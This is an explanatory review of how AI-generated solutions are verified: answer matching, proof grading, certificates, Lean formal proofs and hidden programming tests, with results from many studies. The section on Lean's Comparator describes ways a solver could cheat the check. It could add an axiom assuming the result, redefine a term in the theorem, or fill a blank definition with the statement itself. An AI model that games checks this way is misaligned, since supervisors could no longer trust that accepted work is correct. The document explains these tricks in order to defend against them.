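The written reasoning also blocks the argument that a checker can be used as a solver. A checker that needs a derivation can't be run on the bare numbers from 0 to 999, so using it to solve the problem would require generating possible derivations, and there are far too many to try. Checking a derivation can therefore take little work even when the problem is extremely hard, which is also why proofs differ so much from short answers. The written reasoning helps less if it skips the difficult step, and a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

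*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers evidence that models find checking easier than solving, but it is weaker than it appears. Three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged their own steps, with human annotators deciding which steps were correct. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a verifier that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps that were correct, so its two shares would be equal. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than approving everything, which is a low standard.

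### How well unaided models judge answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, using 2,347 mathematics problems, from school exercises to AIME, and 15 language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote solutions and judged solutions from all 15 models, including its own. The verifier was given the problem and the full solution but not the reference answer, and it reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

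Verifiers accepted correct solutions more often as problems got easier, but the rate at which they caught wrong solutions showed no clear trend. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that verifiers rejected 49.0 per cent of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent in the easiest.

Case studies by Zhou, Xu and colleagues suggest why verifiers reject correct answers to hard problems. Even with the written reasoning available, verifiers often seem to make their own key by solving the problem and comparing their result with the candidate answer. On a hard problem their result is likely to be wrong, so a correct answer doesn't match it. This is the second half of the checker-solver argument, applied to an unreliable solver.

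The strength of the model that wrote the solution had a larger effect on the opposite error, accepting a wrong solution. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 per cent of the wrong solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The case studies again suggest that this is because weak models tend to contradict themselves, whereas strong ones can miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake.

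Suppose a model's solutions are right 70 per cent of the time and the verifier accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones. If the verifier catches 68 per cent of wrong solutions, a solution it accepts has an 87 per cent chance of being correct. If it catches only 17 per cent, that chance falls to 73 per cent, barely above the 70 per cent without a check.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues scored verifiers by averaging the rates at which they accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones, so guessing would score 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, scores rose steadily with the verifier's ability to solve problems. On hard problems, which the models solved 10 to 30 per cent of the time, scores levelled off near 0.65. They conclude that larger verifiers alone cannot overcome the difficulty. That conclusion is too broad, because the best verifiers they used date from 2025 and "hard" means hard for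 the 15 models in the study. A newer model may find some of the same problems easy. On later models' solutions to competition mathematics, the unaided scorer in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* did considerably better than chance.

Lu and colleagues measured how much a verifier improves the answers a user gets. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a solver is right 60 per cent of the time and 75 per cent of the accepted solutions are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own work and largest when the verifier came from a different family of models. Verifiers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. If a verifier solves the round-table problem again and misreads it the same way the solver did, it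 will also get 4320 and accept the wrong answer.

Part of the difference between families may also come from the strength of the solvers. When a strong model checks itself, there is little room for a gain because its solutions are mostly correct, and its errors are harder to catch, according to Zhou, Xu and colleagues. Checks on other families include many weaker solvers. Lu and colleagues also suggest that strong models have already checked their work while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73 per cent from DeepSeek models, against 1 to 2 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

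AIME, Sudoku and school arithmetic problems were among the tasks with the larger gains in this study, while questions about specialist facts gained less. This is compatible with the inequality, which allows a check to take several hundred times less work than a solution and doesn't cover imperfect verifiers. Lu and colleagues also treat AIME as an outlier and suspect that some models had met similar problems in training.

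### Matching an answer to the key

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same verifiers with and without the answer key. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong response, and at least two people checked every label. With the reference answer in its prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B judged 92.0 per cent of responses correctly, while the much larger Qwen3-235B judged 80.2 per cent correctly without it. The smallest model tested, Llama-3.2-1B, got no benefit from the key and did worse than guessing either way, so checking against a key still requires some ability.

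The verifier must now decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. For AIME this is nearly trivial once the verifier has found the final number in the response. Other answers can be written in several equivalent ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5, or a factored polynomial and its expansion. No program can get all such comparisons right, because Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that equality is undecidable for a fairly ordinary class of expressions involving sines, exponentials and absolute values. Competition answers are rarely that complicated, and most errors in practice have more mundane causes.

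Yan and colleagues sorted the answers into four types and compared Math-Verify, a popular library of matching rules, with language models. Math-Verify and the models all had the key. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 83.6 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8 | 77.8 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
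| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 |

Math-Verify's low figures need careful reading, because half the responses are wrong and a rule that rejected everything would score 50 per cent. A score of 8.6 per cent presumably means that answers the library couldn't parse counted as errors, whether they were right or wrong. *AutoVerifier* reports 67.0 per cent for Math-Verify on the same benchmark, while Yan and colleagues report an average of 45.9. The 21-point difference must come largely from how each team set up and scored the library.

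Gupta and Joshi found the same sensitivity elsewhere. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same set of rewritten answers, all exactly equivalent to the reference. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures on answers it should have handled. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99 per cent of the answers they accept are correct, but they recognise only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, that share falls to between 35 and 58 per cent. Some checkers do accept wrong answers. One allows an answer to be off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, so in a counting problem it would wrongly accept 14,401 for 14,400.

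Language models handle unfamiliar forms better, but they make other mistakes. Yan and colleagues found that models often rejected correct answers because a list of values was in a different order or an expression was not simplified. GPT-4o judged only 78 per cent of answers in the form of equations correctly. Models also accept wrong answers. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a small language model with a strict symbolic matcher and counted 34 of 156 formula answers, or 22 per cent, as wrongly accepted by the model. Some of those may have been the matcher's mistakes, since in a separate check with a stronger model, about 68 per cent of the answers that model accepted and the matcher rejected were either correct or had a faulty reference. The matcher's grading errors affected about 8.7 per cent of responses overall but 0.7 per cent on AIME, so restricting answers to whole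 numbers removes nearly all of the matching problem.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from responses on which five strong models had split three to two. Their best verifier, GPT-4o, scored 72.6 per cent. That is only 1.7 points better than rejecting every response, because 709 of the 1,000 were wrong. Matching has improved since then. In *AutoVerifier*'s experiments, the newer GPT-5.4-Mini scored 90.3 per cent with the benchmark's ordinary prompt.

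*AutoVerifier* adds rules learned from a verifier's mistakes. The system runs the verifier on 5,000 labelled examples, groups its recurring errors and drafts a rule for each group. One such rule accepts 6.79 for a reference of 6.79 Nm if the question specifies the unit. A rule becomes code only if it introduces no new errors when rerun on all the examples. If the code abstains, the language model decides. Across four benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 91.0 to 93.1 per cent with the same model, and the code settled about a third of the cases by itself.

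Better matching can't settle every disagreement, because the question sometimes doesn't specify what counts as the same answer. If the reference answer is 1 + π, an exact calculation should reject 1 + 3.14, but an engineering exercise that expects a rounded value might accept it. *AutoVerifier* examined 80 of the remaining disagreements between its verifier and the labels, and attributed 27 to the verifier and 53 to ambiguity or to the labels.

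## Proofs and other solutions that can be checked without a key

A verifier can check a completed sudoku without an answer key by comparing the grid with the printed clues and confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Having the published solution might save a minute. A bare answer such as 1440, by contrast, contains no evidence that it is right.

### Certificates

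Computer scientists call a solution of this kind a certificate. It is text that a fixed, fast procedure can use to confirm a claim, and no such text exists for a false claim. The factors 83 and 97 certify that 8051 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them. Graph colouring is the task of colouring the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A valid colouring certifies that the colours it uses are enough, because anyone can check each line. A recorded colouring would be a poor answer key, since most networks have many valid colourings and comparing answers with the recorded one would reject nearly all of them.

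The class NP makes the idea precise. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time checking program A and a polynomial p such that, for every instance x,

the answer to x is yes ⇔ some y with |y| ≤ p(|x|) makes A(x, y) accept,

where |x| is the length of x in symbols. Every true "yes" therefore has a certificate of manageable length, and no false one does. The program A takes the problem and the candidate, and has no third input where a key could go. The definition doesn't require that anyone can find y in a reasonable time.

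NP guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. A colouring proves that three colours are enough for a network, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every network that needs more. Four points with a line between every pair prove that three colours are too few, but some networks need a fourth colour without containing such a group. A verifier given "impossible" as the candidate answer may be no more able to check it than one given a bare number.

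### When a language model does the checking

Membership in NP guarantees that a fast checking program exists, but a language model may still do the check incorrectly. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The model had to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, colour small networks, and plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The planning task had two versions with the same structure. Blocksworld describes the actions in ordinary words, and Mystery Blocksworld replaces those with unrelated words such as "succumb".

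In one set-up, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it under a separate prompt and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In another, an exact program judged the solutions and returned only "right" or "wrong". The first three columns of figures give the percentage of 100 problems solved. The last column comes from a separate test of GPT-4 as a verifier.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker | Correct solutions that GPT-4 rejected (%) |
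|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 97.1 |

Self-checking made the results worse on three tasks and better on Blocksworld, while the exact checker improved the results on all four. Most of the damage came from the model rejecting its own correct answers (last column) and then replacing them with worse ones. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Its verdicts were right 72.4 per cent of the time, less than the 76.4 per cent it would have scored by rejecting everything. The exact checker for this task was a single loop over the lines of the network.

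The most telling comparison is between the two planning tasks, which use different names for the actions. A program checks a plan by following its actions in order, whatever they are called. GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15.5 per cent of correct plans in one task and 97.1 per cent in the other, so it was evidently not following that procedure reliably.

Most of the gain from the exact checker came from having several guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 learned from the checker's verdicts. When Stechly and colleagues dropped the feedback, asked the same question up to 15 times and kept any answer that the checker accepted, the model solved 28, 40, 68 and 9 per cent of the problems. None of the checkers used an answer key, so their verdicts are auxiliary information for anyone who has the programs. Newer models would presumably do much better on such small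 puzzles, but a supervisor who has an exact program has little reason to ask a language model instead. The harder cases are solutions that no program can check directly, such as proofs in ordinary prose.

### What a reference proof adds

A written proof should also contain the evidence needed to check it. A verifier can follow it step by step, as with a chain of thought. It is a less explicit certificate than a colouring because authors skip steps that the verifier has to fill in, but x and y still contain everything that makes the proof valid or invalid. A reference proof should therefore save work without supplying a missing fact. If so, giving one to a capable verifier should shorten its work considerably and change its verdicts only slightly.

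Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained the model Qwen3-30B to judge proofs from a set of about 3,000 graded by people. Adding the ground-truth proof or a marking scheme to the prompt improved its performance on held-out proofs by only 2 to 3 per cent.

That fits the prediction, but the collection leaves little room for a larger gain. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that its human graders are right only about 90 per cent of the time. Shortcuts can also score well on it. They tried a rule that rejected every solution to a problem containing the word "triangle" and otherwise accepted only solutions with a dashed divider. This rule scored 65 per cent on the test set, ahead of GPT-4.1. A verifier in training can pick up patterns like these, and a reference proof doesn't help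 with them.

Their results for untrained models on other data are more informative. The figures below show precision, the percentage of accepted solutions that were correct. For the short-answer problems, the "marking scheme" was only the right answer.

| Solutions judged | Qwen3-30B alone | Qwen3-30B with scheme | GPT-OSS-120B alone | GPT-OSS-120B with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 proofs from 2025 contests | 22.9 | 24.5 | 46.3 | 44.3 |
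| 429 proofs from 2022–2025 contests | 39.2 | 60.8 | 73.6 | 80.0 |
| Solutions to 19 short-answer problems | 60.4 | 92.3 | 86.2 | 99.6 |

The key made a large difference to both models on short answers. The scheme made almost no difference on the first set of proofs, and on the second it helped the weaker model far more than the stronger one. As predicted, the scheme also reduced the work of judging, with GPT-OSS-120B writing about 38 per cent less text per judgement on the first set and 47 per cent less on the second.

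A verifier can also overlook errors when it has a reference proof. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard problems. All of the proofs contained critical mistakes, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Giving it a correct solution did not fix this.

### Partial credit

Reference material helped more in a study of finer grading. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts mark 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7, the scale of the major olympiads. The second set of proofs in the table comes from this collection. They measured how far language models' marks were from the experts'. With only the problem and the proof, OpenAI's o3 was off by 1.68 points on average. A reference solution reduced this to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and the two together to 0.96. For DeepSeek-R1, the reference solution barely helped,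 reducing the error from 2.84 to 2.74, but the marking scheme reduced it to 1.30.

I think the main reason for the difference is that a mark out of seven measures something other than whether a proof is valid. For example, the marking scheme for a polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) awards two points for showing that two of the polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, and allows at most three to a solution that stops there. A grader could not work out from the problem alone that this step is worth two points rather than one. The experts used the same scheme, although they could depart from it for an unusual approach. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new scheme, generated by the same model and prompt as the original, its agreement with the experts fell. The original scheme therefore supplied information about how these particular experts divided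 the points, which x and y do not determine.

A reference solution contains no such conventions, yet it helped too, probably because an incomplete proof is not a certificate. To judge how complete the proof is, a grader must know what remains to be done, and that isn't in y. Without reference material, o3 overscored the weakest proofs by 1.7 points on average, which Ma and colleagues attribute to difficulty in gauging progress. The missing part is privileged information for a supervisor who can't finish the proof.

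Newer models have not always gained so much. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made 48 candidate proofs by inserting errors into the reference solutions of the 2025 USAMO. They scored the models' agreement with expert marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Giving the models the reference solution and marking scheme raised agreement by only 0.06 on average, even though comparing a candidate with the solution it came from should have exposed the changes. The best model reached 0.53 without them, and no model reached 0.70 with them in the standard tests. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.76.

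Some smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, did better without the material because they couldn't follow the reference solution and invented things about it. A grader can also follow a reference solution too closely. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model with the instructor's proof sometimes marked students down for using a different approach.

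### How strong a proof verifier has to be

If a proof contains the evidence needed to check it, a model might be able to check a proof it could never have written. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, leading models when the paper appeared in April, with four smaller open models. Each model judged olympiad proofs that experts had already graded. Balanced accuracy, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues also used to score verifiers, ranged from 76.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were up to 25 per cent less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

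Prompt wording mattered more than model size. One strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 per cent, mostly because it led the model to reject correct proofs.

The smaller models' extra errors were nearly all false acceptances, the opposite of GPT-4's problem with colourings. Sometimes a model repeated a flawed step and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and treated the proof as complete. One of the prompts that Naik and colleagues found makes use of this gap-filling by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. They combined eight such prompts in twelve calls and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 per cent, and Qwen3.5-35B matched the frontier models on some of the data.

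So a frontier model doesn't seem necessary for proofs of this kind, if the supervisor can make twelve calls to a smaller one. But the frontier models were wrong about one time in eight, so matching them doesn't make a verifier reliable. The finished verifier reads no reference proof, but Naik and colleagues used reference proofs and marking schemes to label the errors that guided their search for prompts.

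### Formal proofs and the trusted statement

Checking a formal proof requires no judgement about whether a step follows. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, treats a theorem as a type, which is roughly a specification of what would count as a proof of it. A proof is an expression, and Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, checks by fixed rules that the expression has the required type. The check fails if the proof has a gap, even one that a human reader would forgive. A proof that passes is a certificate in the full sense, whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

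A solver can still cheat around the kernel. It might add an axiom that assumes the result, or keep the wording of a theorem about primes and change the definition of "prime". Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources that guards against both. The supervisor writes a Challenge file, which contains the theorem with a placeholder where the proof should go. The solver returns a Solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then does the following:

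1. It builds both files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what malicious code can do.
2. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition its statement relies on, is the same in both.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the solution through the kernel, and optionally through a second one in case the first has a bug.

All this depends on the Challenge file being trustworthy. Comparator can't check whether the formal theorem matches the intended problem. If someone translating the round-table problem misreads it in the way that gives 4320, the formal statement that there are 4320 seatings is a true theorem. A solver can prove it, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof. Other slips are harder to spot. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied faithfully from a textbook may mean something different in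 Lean.

Checking is harder when the supervisor doesn't know the answer and so can't write it into the theorem. Comparator allows the Challenge file to leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem, by defining a statement equivalent to it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define the statement as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. In the round-table problem, a solver could likewise define the answer as "the number of seatings that obey the rule". The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a human one, for every solution that fills in a blank.

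Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) divide the checking this way in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*. Comparator checks that a proof establishes the formal theorem, and a separate language model looks for solutions that rest on a misreading of the task or prove "a nearby statement". With GPT-5.6 Sol, their system produced accepted proofs for all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formalised university competition problems. For physics problems, a model also writes the formal statement. A reviewing model rejects versions that omit a physical law or assume the answer, and the system freezes the statement before attempting a proof. The reviewing model can make mistakes that the kernel won't catch.

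Lean also runs a public leaderboard, where new problems go through a review before they join the benchmark. When a solution arrives, Lean discards the solver's copy of the Challenge file and uses the original. In the Lean Prover Community's chat archive, someone suggested extracting challenge files automatically from long AI-written proofs, so that people would have only the statement and definitions to read. The objection was that the tool must not rely on a file taken from an untrusted source.

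Someone has to prepare a trusted statement in advance, as with an answer key, but they need to understand the problem, not solve it. A supervisor who employs someone fluent in both the mathematics and Lean can produce the statement from x alone, so it is auxiliary information for that supervisor even if nobody yet knows a proof.

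## Programming: what hidden tests supply

A test of a program consists of an input and an expected output, and the output is harder to get. Take the largest-sum problem, which asks for the largest sum of one or more consecutive numbers in a list. Anyone can write down the list −3, −1, −2 as an input, but to give the expected output, −1, a person has to know what a correct program would print.

The faulty program from the opening section, which starts its best value at 0, correctly prints 7 for the list 1, −2, 3, 4 but prints 0 for −3, −1, −2. The 0 doesn't look wrong until someone compares it with the correct answer, −1.

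Software engineers call the difficulty of getting that −1 the test oracle problem, where an oracle is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed the research in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They found that checking outputs was holding back automated testing, even though nearly four decades of research on generating inputs automatically had been quite successful. If no other oracle exists, a person has to read the outputs. Weyuker (1982) pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* that even this can fail, because people write some programs to find an answer that nobody knows.

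Only hidden tests raise this difficulty. Public tests count as part of the problem, because the setter prints both their inputs and their expected outputs in the statement. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected problems from 13 contest platforms and found that the official tests for most of them were proprietary. Some organisers release their tests after a contest, but a supervisor who could not have worked out the expected outputs still depends on the organisers for them.

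### Failures that need no expected output

A checker can recognize some failures without knowing the right answer. A program that crashes or never stops has failed, and Barr and colleagues call a check for such faults an implicit oracle. Contest problems also state a time limit, so a checker needs only a clock to reject a program that is too slow.

The tester still has to find an input that makes the program slow. In an example from He et al., a program must add up the distances from every point in a tree (a branching network with one point as its root) to the root. A naive program walks each path separately. In a random tree with 100,000 points, the paths are short and the program takes a few million steps at most. If the points form a single chain, it takes about five billion. A tester can see the program time out without knowing the right sum, but probably never will if they try only random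 trees.

An output can also be obviously impossible. DevelopSense, a software testing site, gives the example of a program that reports a cosine of 4.2. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the result is wrong for any angle. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies checks of this kind to accounting software that AI agents wrote from a specification. The books must balance to the cent after every document.

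Comparing two outputs can reveal an error even when each looks plausible alone. Testers call a rule that links a program's outputs on different inputs a metamorphic relation. In the largest-sum problem, adding 2 to every number must raise the answer by at least 2, since the stretch with the largest sum contains at least one number. The faulty program prints 0 for [−3, −1, −2] and 1 for [−1, 1, 0], a rise of only 1, so the tester knows that at least one output is wrong without working out either correct answer.

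Other true relations do not expose this fault. Reversing a list leaves the largest sum unchanged, and doubling every number doubles it, but the program satisfies both relations on all-negative lists because it prints 0 for every such list. Somebody has to think of a relation that the fault violates, and Barr and colleagues consider the automatic discovery of relations the biggest challenge for the method. All these checks come from the problem statement, so they are auxiliary information for a supervisor who can think of them.

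### Expected outputs from another program

A supervisor can often get expected outputs by writing a second program that is slow but simple. Testers call an independently written version of a program a pseudo-oracle. For the largest-sum problem, a slow program that tries every stretch can instantly compute the correct answers for all 155 lists of one to three whole numbers from −2 to 2. The faulty program gets 14 of them wrong, all those with only negative numbers.

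Hidden tests for this problem are therefore auxiliary. But if the writer of the slow program misreads the statement and allows an empty stretch, with a sum of 0, the two programs will agree on the wrong answer. The slow program may also take too long on large inputs. At a billion subsets a second, it would need 36 years to find the best subset of 60 objects. The supervisor can still test small cases, since 20 objects have only about a million subsets. To catch a fault that appears only in large cases, the supervisor needs either a fast, correct program or a person who has one.

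An older version of the same software can serve as the second program. In some of the tasks set by Liu and colleagues, an agent must repair scientific software that no longer runs on current systems. The agent has only the broken copy, but the supervisor can run the original in its old environment and record what it does. For QuPath, a program that analyses microscope images, the repaired version had to find the same cells on a test slide as the official release. These records are hidden from the agent but are not privileged, because the supervisor knows how to produce them.

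### A failed test refutes, but a passed test does not certify

One wrong output shows that a program is incorrect, but a right output shows only that it works on that input. Passing all the tests proves a program correct only when the tests cover every possible input, which is feasible for a circuit with 20 on-off switches, since they have about a million possible settings. For circuits without memory, Liu and colleagues use a logic solver to prove that a circuit matches its specification on every setting. Most programs accept far too many inputs to test them all, and few supervisors have a proof.

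If a program is wrong on a share e of random inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A program that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs passes 100 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. It takes 299 tests to reduce that probability below 0.05.

The fault in the largest-sum program is harder to catch because it appears only when every number is negative. If a tester draws random lists of ten numbers, each equally likely to be negative or not, only one list in 1,024 will expose the fault on average, and a tester who tries 100 lists will miss it 91 per cent of the time. A tester who thinks to try an all-negative list will catch it with one test.

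A failed test shows that a program is wrong only if the expected output is right and the comparison accepts every valid answer. He et al. found that 25.4 per cent of their problems needed a special judging program, for example because the items of a set may come in any order. It is easy to build a verifier that rejects correct work by mistake. Liu et al. found 28 defects in their own verifiers, 24 of which caused correct work to be rejected.

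*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* measured how reliably passing the public tests indicates that a program is correct. The small model Qwen3-4B wrote programs for three collections of coding problems, with the public tests as the verifier.

| Collection | Wrong programs that failed the public tests (%) | Wrong programs among those that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 87.9 | 64.5 |
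| LiveCodeBench | 89.2 | 24.0 |
| CodeContests | 91.3 | 20.7 |

The public tests caught about 90% of the wrong programs in every collection. Even so, nearly two thirds of the programs that passed them in TACO were wrong, compared with about a fifth in CodeContests.

In the same experiments, the models also looked for errors in their own solutions without any tests, using OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Of the solutions they flagged, 96 to 97 per cent were wrong, so a rejection was nearly as trustworthy as a failed test. But Qwen3-4B flagged only 12.5 per cent of its wrong solutions, and the larger Qwen3-8B only 8.8 per cent. The published rates imply that about 49 per cent of Qwen3-4B's solutions were wrong before this check, as were 46 per cent of those that passed it.

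### The share of accepted candidates that are correct

A short calculation explains why similar tests gave such different results. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A share pt of all candidates is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is therefore

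pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose p = 0.1, t = 1 and f = 0.05. Out of 1,000 candidates, all 100 correct ones pass, along with 45 of the 900 wrong ones. The share of passing candidates that are correct is 100/145, or about 0.69.

On CodeContests, 25 per cent of Qwen3-4B's programs were correct, and 8.7 per cent of the wrong ones passed the public tests. The formula then gives 20.7 per cent of the passing programs as wrong, which matches the measured figure. For TACO, the same formula implies that only about 6 per cent of the model's programs were correct. TACO's public tests caught nearly as large a share of the wrong programs, but many more of the programs were wrong.

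The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. A system that keeps generating programs until one passes will more often have something to submit, but what it submits is no more likely to be correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the exact version. Suppose a system draws N independent candidates for one problem and submits a random one of those accepted, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Its chance of submitting a correct candidate is

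[pt / s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], where s = pt + (1 − p)f.

Here, s is the chance that a single candidate passes. As N grows, the second bracket approaches 1 and the success rate approaches its ceiling, pt/s. The figures below use p = 0.1 and t = 1.

| Samples | Chance of success if no wrong candidate passes | Chance of success if 5 per cent of wrong candidates pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
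| 10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

With five samples the false acceptances hardly matter. With fifty they account for nearly all the failures.

The ceiling depends on t and f only through their ratio, so a stricter verifier can raise it even if it also rejects more correct work. If the verifier accepted half of the correct candidates and 0.5 per cent of the wrong ones, the ceiling would rise from 0.69 to 0.92. A stricter verifier needs more samples, however, and when there is only one, strictness lowers the success rate. Iyengar examined an AI agent's attempts to fix bugs in real software projects, with a language model judging each fix. Submitting only approved fixes reduced the success rate for a single attempt from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the judge rejected correct fixes and the agent had no other attempt to submit.

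Repeating a check raises the ceiling only if it cuts false acceptances relative to true ones. Running the same test twice on an ordinary program doesn't help, because the program will print the same output again. Iyengar compared one verdict from a language model with a majority vote of nine. On mathematics questions, the vote raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent and acceptance of correct ones from 93.1 to 95.5, so the ratio of false to true acceptances got slightly worse. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judge models. On a set of hard science questions, however, the vote raised the success rate with 64 samples by 4.8 points. A new test input is more useful than a repeated verdict if it exposes a fault that the earlier inputs missed.

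### Hard problems and the limits of resampling

In a real collection of problems, p, the chance that one attempt is correct, varies from problem to problem. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, solved competition mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct solution 96 per cent of the time. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61 per cent. It is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

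When a model can't solve a problem at all, every accepted candidate is wrong. If 5 per cent of wrong candidates pass, ten samples lead to a wrong submission 40 per cent of the time, and 100 samples do so 99 per cent of the time. More samples therefore help on problems of medium difficulty, but on the hardest ones they mostly result in a wrong answer where there would have been none.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this limit when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying often enough. The study used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with its original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge correctness. For several weaker models, the share of correct programs among those that passed the original tests was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt,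 so those models could not have caught up with GPT-4o however many programs they wrote.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalize wrong submissions. If a correct program scores 1 and a wrong one loses c, submitting an accepted program raises the expected score only when its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). At c = 4 that threshold is 0.8, so if the chance cannot exceed 0.69, the best policy is to submit nothing. In their experiments with c = 4, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four models tested, even with no penalty for computation. At lower values of c, the best number differed a lot between model families, for reasons they could not identify.

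The models are old now, and a stronger model has a higher p, which raises the ceiling. But its mistakes are also harder to catch, as they were in mathematics. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs passing HumanEval's original tests rose from 1.5 per cent for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, which is confusing because they stress that weaker models do worse. The two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Iyengar divides the wrong programs that pass by all wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues, when comparing models, divide them by all programs that pass.

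Both findings can hold at once. Suppose the weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and the strong one 90 per cent. With the rates above, 12 per cent of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the strong model's. A supervisor who has measured f for one model's programs should still remeasure it when the model changes, because the old figure will probably be too low for a stronger model.

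### Building stronger tests

For a given model, a supervisor can raise the ceiling by finding tests that let fewer wrong programs through. The tests in popular data sets could be much stricter. He et al. report that 60 per cent of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong, and that 46 per cent of those that pass in CodeContests give right answers but are too slow to pass human-written tests.

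The paper's own method, HARDTESTGEN, handles inputs and outputs separately. A language model, GPT-4o, makes the inputs in three ways. It writes ten small ones directly, imitating the samples in the problem statement. It also writes a program that generates random legal inputs, or, if the answer falls into categories such as yes and no, one such program for each category. Finally, it describes flawed solutions that someone might submit and writes programs that generate inputs to make those solutions fail. For the largest-sum problem, it might describe a solution that mishandles all-negative lists and then generate such lists. GPT-4o also writes a program that discards illegal inputs.

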